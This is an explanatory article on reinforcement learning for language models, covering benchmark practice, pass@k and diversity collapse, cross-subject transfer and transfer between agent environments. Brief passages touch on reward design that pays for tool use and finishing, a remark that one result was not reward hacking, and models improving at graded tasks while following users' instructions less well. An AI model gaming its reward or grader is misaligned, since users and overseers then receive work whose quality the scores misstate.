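The story supports practice more strongly than the authors need, because the runners were training for the Olympic race itself, while a benchmark is usually a stand-in for something else. The defense of practice is a good one when the benchmark matches the actual job. If a hospital wanted a model to suggest diagnoses from records laid out exactly as in MIMIC-CDM, training on such records would be ordinary preparation. The same applies to a business that follows Microsoft's advice and trains a model against an evaluation set built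 from its own work.

Multiple choice is at the other extreme. People don't use models to choose among four listed answers, one of which is sure to be correct, so skill at doing so has little value of its own, and it accounted for most of the 7-point lead on MMLU. Mathematics problems and repairs to open-source software fall in between. People want help with both, but their requests may be vague, and they may want more than a solution that passes a fixed set of tests.

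So the defense holds only under fairly narrow conditions. The job has to present tasks in the form the test uses, its standard of success has to match the grader's, and whoever quotes the score has to use it only as evidence about that job. Companies' announcements most easily break the third condition, because they can readily turn a score on one kind of task into a claim that the model is more capable in general.

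Which of the two invented models is better depends on how the customer will use it. For a customer whose work is exactly the benchmark's task and who will use the model as released, X is better because it scores 70 to Y's 64, and it doesn't matter that practice produced the difference. If the same customer can fine-tune the model, Y is better, scoring 80 to X's 72. Y is also better for a different kind of work, provided that general ability carries over to that work and X's practice doesn't.

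## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or concentrates existing ones

Wang and Heckel's experiment did not show whether practice gave their base model a new ability or only brought out one it already had. Researchers test for this by giving a base model hundreds of attempts at each problem before any RL. If it succeeds even occasionally, later training may only have made those successes more frequent.

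### What many attempts measure

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over the benchmark's problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is roughly the share of problems that the model can solve within 256 attempts.

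Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, in 2 percent of attempts. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A in one attempt | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Chance of solving B in one attempt | 0.02 | 0 |
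| Average pass@1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Average pass@256 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Given 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, since 1 − 0.98^256 is about 0.994. The trained model will almost certainly solve A but can't solve B however often it tries. The trained model is better for up to 34 attempts, after which the base model is better.

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

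1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For instance, a model that solves a problem in 3 of 256 attempts has an estimated pass@64 of 0.58 on that problem.

### The case that training only sharpens

Training "sharpens" a model if it concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce, and "expands" it if the model becomes able to solve new problems. The claim that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sharpens without expanding goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared base models, or in some cases instruction-tuned ones, with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt.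 With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others during training.

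| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same test, three finished with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's. The narrowing therefore took time to appear and didn't occur under every algorithm, but none of the algorithms raised pass@256 by much.

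Lists of the problems each model solved also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates existing abilities. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of those.

Some of the base model's successes may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer nearly two-thirds of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after removing problems that looked easy to guess, they found one for five of six problems, not counting a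 seventh that was unclear. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing is an unlikely explanation because a solution must pass every test.

Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, and a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat the base model no matter how many attempts each was given. This fits Wang and Heckel's finding that only the distilled models kept a consistent lead after equal practice. For mathematics problems of this kind, the likelier reading of their experiment is that the base model already had most of the ability.

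### ProRL and longer training

The first major reply was ProRL (2025). *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarizes it as arguing that longer reinforcement learning training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

Yue and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because pass@256 fell further the longer they trained. But they trained for 450 steps of 128 problems each, going through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. ProRL also uses a broad range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model, a frozen copy that training penalizes the model for drifting from. Training longer on varied problems might well have a different effect from repeating the same ones.

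*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages. In its account, early training exploits solutions the model already favors, which can narrow the range of problems it solves, and prolonged training then explores other solutions, which can widen that range. Yue and colleagues' run showed no second stage, so if this account is right, long training alone isn't enough to produce one.

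*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training models, compares a base model with a trained one on 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed. The team therefore canceled a planned long training run. The one-problem difference is no evidence of narrowing, but the lack of any new solution is some evidence against expansion. The team acknowledges that it never tried ProRL's recipe, so its result doesn't show that the recipe fails.

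### How rare solutions disappear

GRPO provides no training signal from a problem when every attempt at it fails. If the model solves a problem 2 percent of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail with probability 0.98^8, or about 85 percent. An early success on problem A makes further successes more likely, and each one is reinforced in turn. Problem B may go many rounds without a success. During those rounds, training on other problems keeps changing the same weights, so the model can lose its rare solution to B before it is ever rewarded for it.

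Zhou (2026) gives this explanation in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* and tests a remedy. Before training on a problem, Zhou samples eight attempts from the base model. If all eight fail, Zhou keeps the trained model close to the base model on that problem instead of applying the usual update. Averaged over three runs on Omni-MATH, pass@256 was 73.0 percent with this remedy, 68.3 percent without it, and 69.1 percent for the base model.

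Zhou's numbers need independent confirmation. The scores for the base model and one of the unprotected runs match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal, even though Zhou trained for 1,000 steps and Yue and colleagues reached those scores after 150. Zhou also reports an average of 654 lost problems among those the base model rarely solved, but only 201 lost problems overall. The arithmetic of missed successes is sound regardless, but how much of the narrowing it explains can only be determined by experiment.

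Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives a loss of this kind mathematically. In Liu's idealized model, there is a fixed set of strategies, and the AI picks strategy j with probability w_j whatever the problem. Training reweights the strategies:

new w_j ∝ old w_j × e^(τ × f_j)

Here f_j is the strategy's average success over all problems, and τ measures the amount of training. The probabilities add up to one, so one strategy can gain only if another loses. If every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any rise in pass@1 lowers the chance of solving at least one problem. If the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained one at some number of attempts.

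Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but this largely follows from assuming that the model has a fixed set of strategies, which training can't add to. The assumptions also prevent the model from matching its strategy to the problem. A real language model reads the problem first, so it could learn to favor one method for geometry and another for counting problems without giving up either. The theorem explains how training can cause losses, but doesn't show that they are inevitable.

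### Diversity collapse as overtraining

Researchers call the combination of rising pass@1 and falling pass@k at large k "diversity collapse". Yuan and colleagues attribute it to training on problems that the model can already solve, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). A small increase in p raises pass@k at this rate:

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

This is large when p is near zero and shrinks very quickly as p grows. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 on that problem is only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. More training can make the model more reliable on the problem, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256, and it continues to concentrate probability on the solutions the model is already most likely to produce.

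Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Stopping early would have avoided much of the loss with almost no reduction in accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues tracked 976 problems from outside the training set to see whether the training had also made any new problems solvable. The base model had failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of these, but it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 that the base model could. They take the 38 as evidence that RLVR expands what a model can solve and that larger losses hide the gains.

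The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gains. A second batch of 256 attempts from the untrained base model would also have solved some of the 265 problems by luck. If the chance of solving a problem hasn't changed, a single correct answer is equally likely to fall in either batch, so one new success is weak evidence of a gain. Five correct answers would all fall in the later batch only about 3 percent of the time. Just 3 of the 38 gains had that many correct answers, compared with 32 of the 152 losses.

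### Learning from problems that the model always fails

Plain outcome rewards work worst on the problems that would expand a model's range, because when all eight attempts at a problem fail equally, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, cites a more general argument by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in GRPO's family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

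However, a model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 1 percent, so those failures don't show that it can never solve the problem. Making more attempts at each problem during training can catch rare successes. If the model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, eight attempts include a success about 15 percent of the time, and 32 attempts about 48 percent. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

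Another way is to penalize failures. Yuan and colleagues give each failed attempt a reward of −1 and don't subtract the group's average. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, training makes each of them less likely, and some of the freed probability may go to a correct solution. When they trained only on such problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

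The base model may still have been able to solve those problems. If a model has a 99 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still fail all eight training attempts 87 percent of the time. Some of the gain may therefore have come from strengthening rare solutions before they disappeared. A refined version of the method, which concentrates on problems with few or no successes, ended within 0.4 points of the base model's pass@256 on three benchmarks where ordinary GRPO or similar training had lost several points. On the 2025 AIME, its pass@256 rose from 53.3 to 63.3 percent. That is a gain of only three problems out of 30, and the team made one training run per method. The results are good evidence that developers can largely avoid diversity collapse, but weaker evidence that they can expand the set of solvable problems.

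A third approach uses a stronger model as a teacher. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted training problems by how many attempts the model needed, up to 256. They showed the model the teacher's worked solutions to a few dozen of the hardest problems, then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds with each of five models, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary training had lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five sets of tests, the base models had left 538 problems unsolved. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but 350 problems were unsolved afterwards, so the trained models must have lost the ability to solve 38 that the base models could solve.

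This is the largest expansion among these experiments, but reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. The worked solutions are a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand a model's range. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The main results give one curriculum-trained model a pass@1 of 63.9 percent on MATH500, while the detailed results give 46.1 percent and list 63.9 percent as its pass@2.

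The base scores are surprisingly low too. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, solves none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 16.7 percent within 256 attempts. A limit on answer length or a required format may have held it back. If so, training made some "unsolved" problems solvable by removing that obstacle. Yuan and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in their own tests, where base models scored higher when the grader was less strict about where the answer appeared.

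Cai and colleagues' results for ordinary RLVR also vary more than the average suggests. RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, more than the curriculum did, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6 to 55.4 percent. Whether training expands or narrows a model's range evidently depends a great deal on the starting model.

Reinforcement learning may add abilities most easily where hard tasks are made up of easier ones. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports an experiment with a model navigating mazes shown as images. Before RLVR, the model could manage only very short routes and never solved a two-turn maze, even in 512 attempts. After RLVR, it solved about 10 percent of two-turn mazes.

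For example, suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 30 percent of the time. It would then complete the whole task about six times in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter tasks raised the success rate to 90 percent per step, the model would complete the long task 35 percent of the time, even though it had learned no new step.

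### What pass@k can settle

Pass@k can show whether a trained model still solves, within k attempts, the problems its base model solved. The evidence is fairly clear that repeated training on a limited set of mathematics problems often makes models lose rare solutions, and that changes to the training can prevent most of this loss.

Pass@k can't firmly separate sharpening from expansion, because the result depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. The ten-step task counts as a new ability if the base model gets 256 attempts, but as an old one if it gets ten million. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random text would contain a correct solution, but they reply that their base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts. That is a fair answer for the problems they studied, but it doesn't rule out expansion on others. *On the Primacy Bias in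 RLVR Training* (2026) offers a compromise close to Yuan and colleagues' view. According to the paper, models mostly rely on features that the base model already has, so they improve mainly on easy problems. Learning hard problems can expand their range, but they forget some easy ones in the process.

How much a fall in pass@256 matters depends on the user. A programmer with a good test suite is worse off when a model loses rare solutions, because they can generate 256 solutions and keep one that passes. Someone who asks for advice and reads one answer benefits from a higher pass@1 and would never have seen the rare solutions. Most of these experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that answered in a single turn, so they provide little evidence about agents that act, observe the results and try again, or about the much larger systems that have solved open problems in mathematics.

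Diversity collapse also does not show that skills fail to transfer. The drop from 69.1 to 63.9 percent occurred on olympiad mathematics, the same kind of problem used in training. A model could lose some rare solutions there and still become better at checking a contract, or it could keep every solution and gain nothing outside mathematics. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* finds that pass@k can rise on tasks unlike the training problems, because the model forgets less there. These results therefore give only limited support to Sutskever's suspicion that RL makes models single-minded. They show that a model may try fewer approaches to the kind of problem it practiced, but testing the critics' premise that learning stays mostly local requires measuring performance on other kinds of problem.

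## Whether reasoning training in one subject helps in others

To find out how far learning spreads, researchers train a model on one subject, usually mathematics, and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by RL, with reward only for correct final answers, and two others learned by imitating a larger model's correct solutions.

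The RL copy's average on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7 to 53.8 percent. Its score also rose from 29.7 to 40.6 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 42.6 to 57.7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, its average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 percent, while the averages of the two copies trained by imitation fell to 29.0 and 21.1 percent. Huan and colleagues also found that RL changed the model's word choices and internal representations less than imitation did. They concluded that RL on mathematics generalizes well and that imitation often makes a model forget.

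They summarize transfer in an index:

Transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on the mathematics tests)

A relative gain is the rise in score divided by the score before training, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the index. On the four other reasoning tests, the RL copy's index was 79.6. Most of that came from ACPBench, a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent, a relative gain of 511 percent. Another team later tested the same base model on ACPBench and reported a score of 54.3 percent. That team's RL-trained version scored 66.1 percent, close to the 65.4 that Huan and colleagues reported, so the two teams' results differ mainly for the untrained model. With a starting score of 54.3, the index would be about 14, and the transfer looks much smaller, though the gains in programming and science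 remain.

### The same mathematics problems in two models

The later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 of Huan and colleagues' problems, with the same RL settings. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

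| Test | Qwen3, before → after | Gemma-3, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
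| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Some of the opposite changes in score are too small to mean much, but those on planning, common sense and tool use are large. However, the models differed in prior training as well as family. Qwen was a base model, while Gemma's developers had already trained it to follow instructions. Qwen could therefore gain on many tests just by learning to give its answer in the expected form. Gemma also learned much less mathematics from the same problems, so it had less to transfer.

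Results can differ even when two teams train the same model on the same problems. Huan and colleagues' RL-trained copy of Qwen gained 5 points on HaluEval, a test of recognizing made-up statements, while Cheng and colleagues' copy lost almost 7. Cheng's copy also scored 33.1 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 55.7 percent for Huan's, so the two teams' training or testing must have differed in ways that affected the scores.

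Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. They compared Qwen's solutions before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their mathematical model, training shifts probability towards the strategies that earned reward on similar training problems and preserves the base model's preferences among those strategies. If training continues to its limit, the other strategies disappear.

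So the same training can help one model and hurt another. In the invented example below, the training problems favor strategies A and C, the new task needs A or B, and both models carry out every strategy perfectly.

| Strategy | Favored by training | Works on the new task | Model 1 chooses it | Model 2 chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 40% | 20% |
| B | No | Yes | 10% | 50% |
| C | Yes | No | 10% | 20% |
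| D | No | No | 40% | 10% |

Before training, model 1 succeeds on the new task 50 percent of the time and model 2 succeeds 70 percent of the time. Training removes strategies B and D. Model 1 then chooses A, which works on the new task, in 40 of every 50 remaining cases, so its success rate rises to 80 percent. Model 2 chooses A in 20 of every 40, so its rate falls to 50 percent. The rates move in opposite directions because model 1 mostly lost a strategy that failed on the new task, while model 2 lost the one that produced most of its successes.

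The theory fits the results but doesn't predict them, because predicting whether Gemma would get better or worse at tool use requires knowing its strategies for that task and how similarly the model processes the task and the training problems. Real training also stops well before the limit, so the losses should be milder than in the example.

### Transfer between pairs of subjects

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and SQL (the language for querying databases), then tested each version on the other three subjects. Their figures are guaranteed minimums, which are lower than the accuracy they measured.

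Zhu and colleagues derived the guarantee for a model's own subject by compressing everything that training had changed into under 1,000 bytes for each subject. A change that small can't store the answers to hundreds of thousands of training problems, so a high training score must mostly reflect something that also works on new problems of the same kind. The guaranteed accuracy, which holds with 95 percent confidence, was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, depending on the subject.

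For a different subject, the guarantee is simply a test score with a margin for sampling error:

Guaranteed accuracy = measured accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of test problems, n is the number of attempts at each, and δ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 2.4 points. The table compares the guaranteed accuracy with the base model's measured accuracy.

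| Trained on | Tested on | Guarantee minus base model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | General knowledge | +25.9 points |
| Mathematics | Programming | Positive |
| Mathematics | SQL | Positive, but the guarantee is below 13 percent |
| Programming or SQL | General knowledge | Positive |
| SQL | Mathematics | −4.0 points |

Nine of the twelve pairs were positive. Mathematics was the best subject to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other subjects. The worst result was the loss in mathematics after training on SQL. Adding back the margin reduces that loss to about 1.6 points of measured accuracy, which is weak evidence that SQL training did any harm. It also raises the gain in general knowledge from mathematics training to about 28 points.

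Zhu and colleagues suggest that mathematical training produces broadly transferable representations, while other subjects don't teach the precision that mathematics needs. Answer format may also explain part of the asymmetry. Their graders for mathematics and general knowledge both check for a final answer in a box, so training in one subject also teaches the answer format for the other. The SQL grader requires a different marker. Compressed SQL training, which changed the base model by under 1,000 bytes, raised its SQL score from about 4 percent to 64 percent. A change that small is more likely to have taught the model how to respond than to have taught it a query language.

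The compression argument gives no guarantee for subjects the researchers haven't tested. In a blog post on the work, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, they say that evaluating models outside the training subject is an open problem when there are no checkable answers. Two of the three researchers had also worked on *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a wide range of open models before and after RL. They now cite it as evidence that the gains from RL are fragile on unseen data.

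Smaller experiments have also produced uneven transfer. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a base model averaged 9.07 percent on puzzles and two versions trained only on mathematics averaged 24.08 and 21.13 percent, but the training made coding worse. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained only on games, improved by 21.8 percent on algebra and 13.1 percent on a set of cognition tasks, although it did poorly on the games. Since the model gained more on algebra than on the games it practiced, it probably learned something general about answering such questions, which could be a way of reasoning or only the expected format.

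### A correct strategy that the model abandons

A model can also learn a sound method, actually use it throughout training, and then stop using it when the problems change. Pang and Wang (2026) produced this failure with an artificial task in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output.

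The task in one of their test problems is to find three inputs for which a function outputs 424331344. The function adds the first and last digits of the input, divides the sum by 5, and makes the remainder the new first digit. It replaces each middle digit with its remainder after division by 5 and drops the last digit.

A solver can work backwards. The output has nine digits, so the input has ten. The eight middle digits must leave the remainders 2, 4, 3, 3, 1, 3, 4 and 4, and the simplest choice is those digits themselves. The first and last digits must add up to a number that leaves remainder 4, such as 4 + 0, 0 + 4 or 3 + 1. This gives three answers:

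4243313440, 0243313444 and 3243313441

Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative, enumeration, means guessing a whole string, running it through the function and guessing again if it fails. Each output digit matches only one input in five, so a random ten-digit string has a one in 5⁹ (about 1.95 million) chance of working. Derivation uses each output digit to rule out four-fifths of the remaining candidates, while a failed guess rules out only one.

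The model trained on 18 functions, using problems that had outputs of four to six digits and required two answers. On six new functions of the same kind, it scored about 91 percent and used derivation in 85 percent of its responses, so it hadn't just memorized the training functions. Pang and Wang made the problems harder by asking for more answers, lengthening the outputs, doing both, or using functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length, as in the example above. Accuracy stayed above 80 percent when the model only had to give more answers, but fell to 6 percent on the functions that change length, where the model used derivation in only 48 percent of its responses. Most failures were loops in which the model kept guessing digits until it reached its output limit.

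The model could derive answers but seems to have chosen its approach too early. Before it had written any analysis of the function, Pang and Wang could predict from its internal activity which strategy it would use. This wasn't reward hacking, because the verifier ran the function on every answer and the model had earned its reward with the intended method.

The researchers largely restored derivation by mixing in problems that looked less like the test. Half the new training set used functions for which each output has exactly one possible input, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to each digit. With only one correct answer, a guess almost never earns reward, so training favors derivation more clearly. The new model was about as accurate as the first on the original kind of problem. On the functions that change length, it used derivation in 91 percent of its responses and was much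 more accurate than the first model. When single-answer problems made up three-quarters of the training, the model used derivation even more but became less accurate. It made more arithmetic mistakes and had less practice finding several answers.

The evidence that this better strategy helps with ordinary mathematics is weak. Across six mathematics tests, the untrained model averaged 35.1 percent, the first trained model 35.9 and the second 39.8. Most of the second model's gain comes from nine more correct answers on three small contests.

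Pang and Wang also chose a base model that would show the effect. They passed over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reached only 27.1 percent on the basic task after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reached 97.8 percent after 20 steps and so left little to study. Their result shows that a strategy can collapse in this way, but not how often this happens in larger models or on natural problems.

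In a less artificial case, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims. Two RL versions reached the same success rate, about 50 percent. One earned partial credit for satisfying a claim's conditions, and the other earned reward only for violating its conclusion. When given true theorems in the same style of prompt, the first recognized 34 percent as true and the second 65 percent. When the prompt asked directly whether the theorem was true, the rates were 73 and 84 percent, so part of the gap came from how the models interpreted the task. All 347 theorems were true, however, so a tendency to answer "true" would also have raised the scores.

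### What the conflicting results have in common

In all these experiments, the effect on a new subject depended on what the model could already do, which strategy the training rewarded, and whether that strategy suited the new task. Little about any of these could be inferred from the score on the training subject. Pang and Wang's two models were almost equally accurate on the original problems, and Zouak and colleagues' two models were almost equally accurate on counterexamples, but the models in each pair performed differently on a closely related task.

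The critics' premise that learning stays mostly local is often wrong if "local" means within a subject, since mathematics training repeatedly improved results in science and planning. But a model can fail on a task even when the instructions and the kind of answer are the same as in its training problems. Subject names are therefore a poor guide to which tasks are similar for a model. *Gym-V* (2026), which tested transfer among six groups of visual tasks, attributes the worst performance losses in its tests to a "default strategy" that works in training but is wrong elsewhere. It also finds that broad training sets transfer better than narrow ones.

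Training on a second subject helped in Cheng and colleagues' experiment too. When they added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its score on AIME 2024 after RL was 46.2 percent, compared with 33.1 percent without them, and its programming also improved. Its score for following instructions fell from 66.2 to 59.6 percent after training on mathematics alone, and to 56.7 percent after training on both subjects.

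That decline is a reason to interpret the gains cautiously. As with Surge AI's office training, a model may have improved at graded tasks in general, and it can do so while getting worse at doing what users ask.

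## Whether agents trained in one environment do better in others

The reasoning experiments mostly tested models that answer in a single turn, but the critique is mainly about agents. If what an agent learns is mostly specific to its training environment, training should improve it a great deal there and little or not at all in other environments.

### A simulated computer shop

Surge AI tested this in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, published in February 2026. The model works as a support agent in the simulated computer shop described earlier, which has more than 2,500 linked records (orders, warranties, rules about which parts fit together) and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Experts wrote each task and a rubric listing the specific things the answer must get right. A second model checks the answer against the rubric, and the reward is the share of items satisfied. In tests, a task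 counts as passed only if the answer satisfies every item.

The best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed only 30.8 percent of the tasks. In one typical failure, GPT-5.2 accepted a truncated list of ten orders. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the price of a computer and added up the prices of the parts without checking whether the shop sold the same machine ready-built for less.

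Surge AI divided its tasks at random, trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 of them in a single pass, and tested it on the other 150. The model's pass rate rose from 25.37 to 36.76 percent, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and almost level with GPT-5.1. But both sets of tasks used the same shop, tools and style of rubric, so the gain could come only from training on tasks like those in the test. Surge AI therefore also tested the model on three benchmarks from other groups. The table shows the scores in percent.

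| Benchmark | What the model does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, simple | Makes one correct tool call | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL, parallel | Makes several tool calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Serves a shop's customers | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon | Completes long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The largest gain came on the benchmark most like the training. The Toolathlon result is better evidence of transfer because its 108 tasks include work unlike the training, such as managing servers and grading coursework. The trained model passed 19 of them in all three runs, up from 10 before training. It still ranked between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4, so anyone who judged it by its results in the shop would have overestimated it.

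Surge AI credits the environment's realism, diversity and quality, but it left comparisons with cruder versions for future work, so a much simpler shop might have worked as well.

### From office tasks to code

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report the results of the office training behind Surge AI's account of the goal loop in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks, which typically take 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. The model rarely solved these tasks at first, so they trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, before using RL.

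| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |

SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2 matter most here because none of the training tasks involved software engineering. The trained model scored 5.8 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. With 731 tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. On the same benchmark, the model ran a formal test in 73.3 percent of its attempts, up from 37.5 percent. Its patches added an average of 112 lines, down from 416, and it reread the same material less often. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was two or three tasks out of 89 and could easily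 be luck.

The model gained most on Toolathlon, but that is the least independent of the five outside tests. The team drew inspiration from Toolathlon for the training collection, reused some of its tool servers, and consulted its leaderboard when choosing which model to train and which to imitate. Without Toolathlon, the average gain on the outside tests falls from 5.4 points to about 4.4.

The reward raises another doubt, because an attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for calling tools, using several different ones and finishing normally. The trained model may therefore have done better partly because it gave up less often. In an earlier evaluation, its score on Toolathlon's office category rose from zero to 16.5 percent, as one would expect if the untrained model had often failed to produce anything that could be graded.

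The imitation stage is a bigger problem for the claim that practice at office work improves coding. Kimi K2.6 had presumably trained on a great deal of code, and it may have brought habits such as careful checking to its office attempts. If Qwen copied them, the office tasks only passed on habits that Kimi already had. Mehta and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate imitation from RL, and they ran the full training only once. They also found that second and third passes through the same 363 tasks made the model worse, and suggest that more varied tasks would help more than further repetition.

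A later experiment from the same company used RL without imitation, but stayed within programming. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 tasks in the format of SWE-bench and 700 in the style of Terminal-Bench. These environments are clearly modeled on benchmarks, although the team says it did not select them to raise a benchmark score. The model improved on all six outside coding benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks, so the training can't have included their items.

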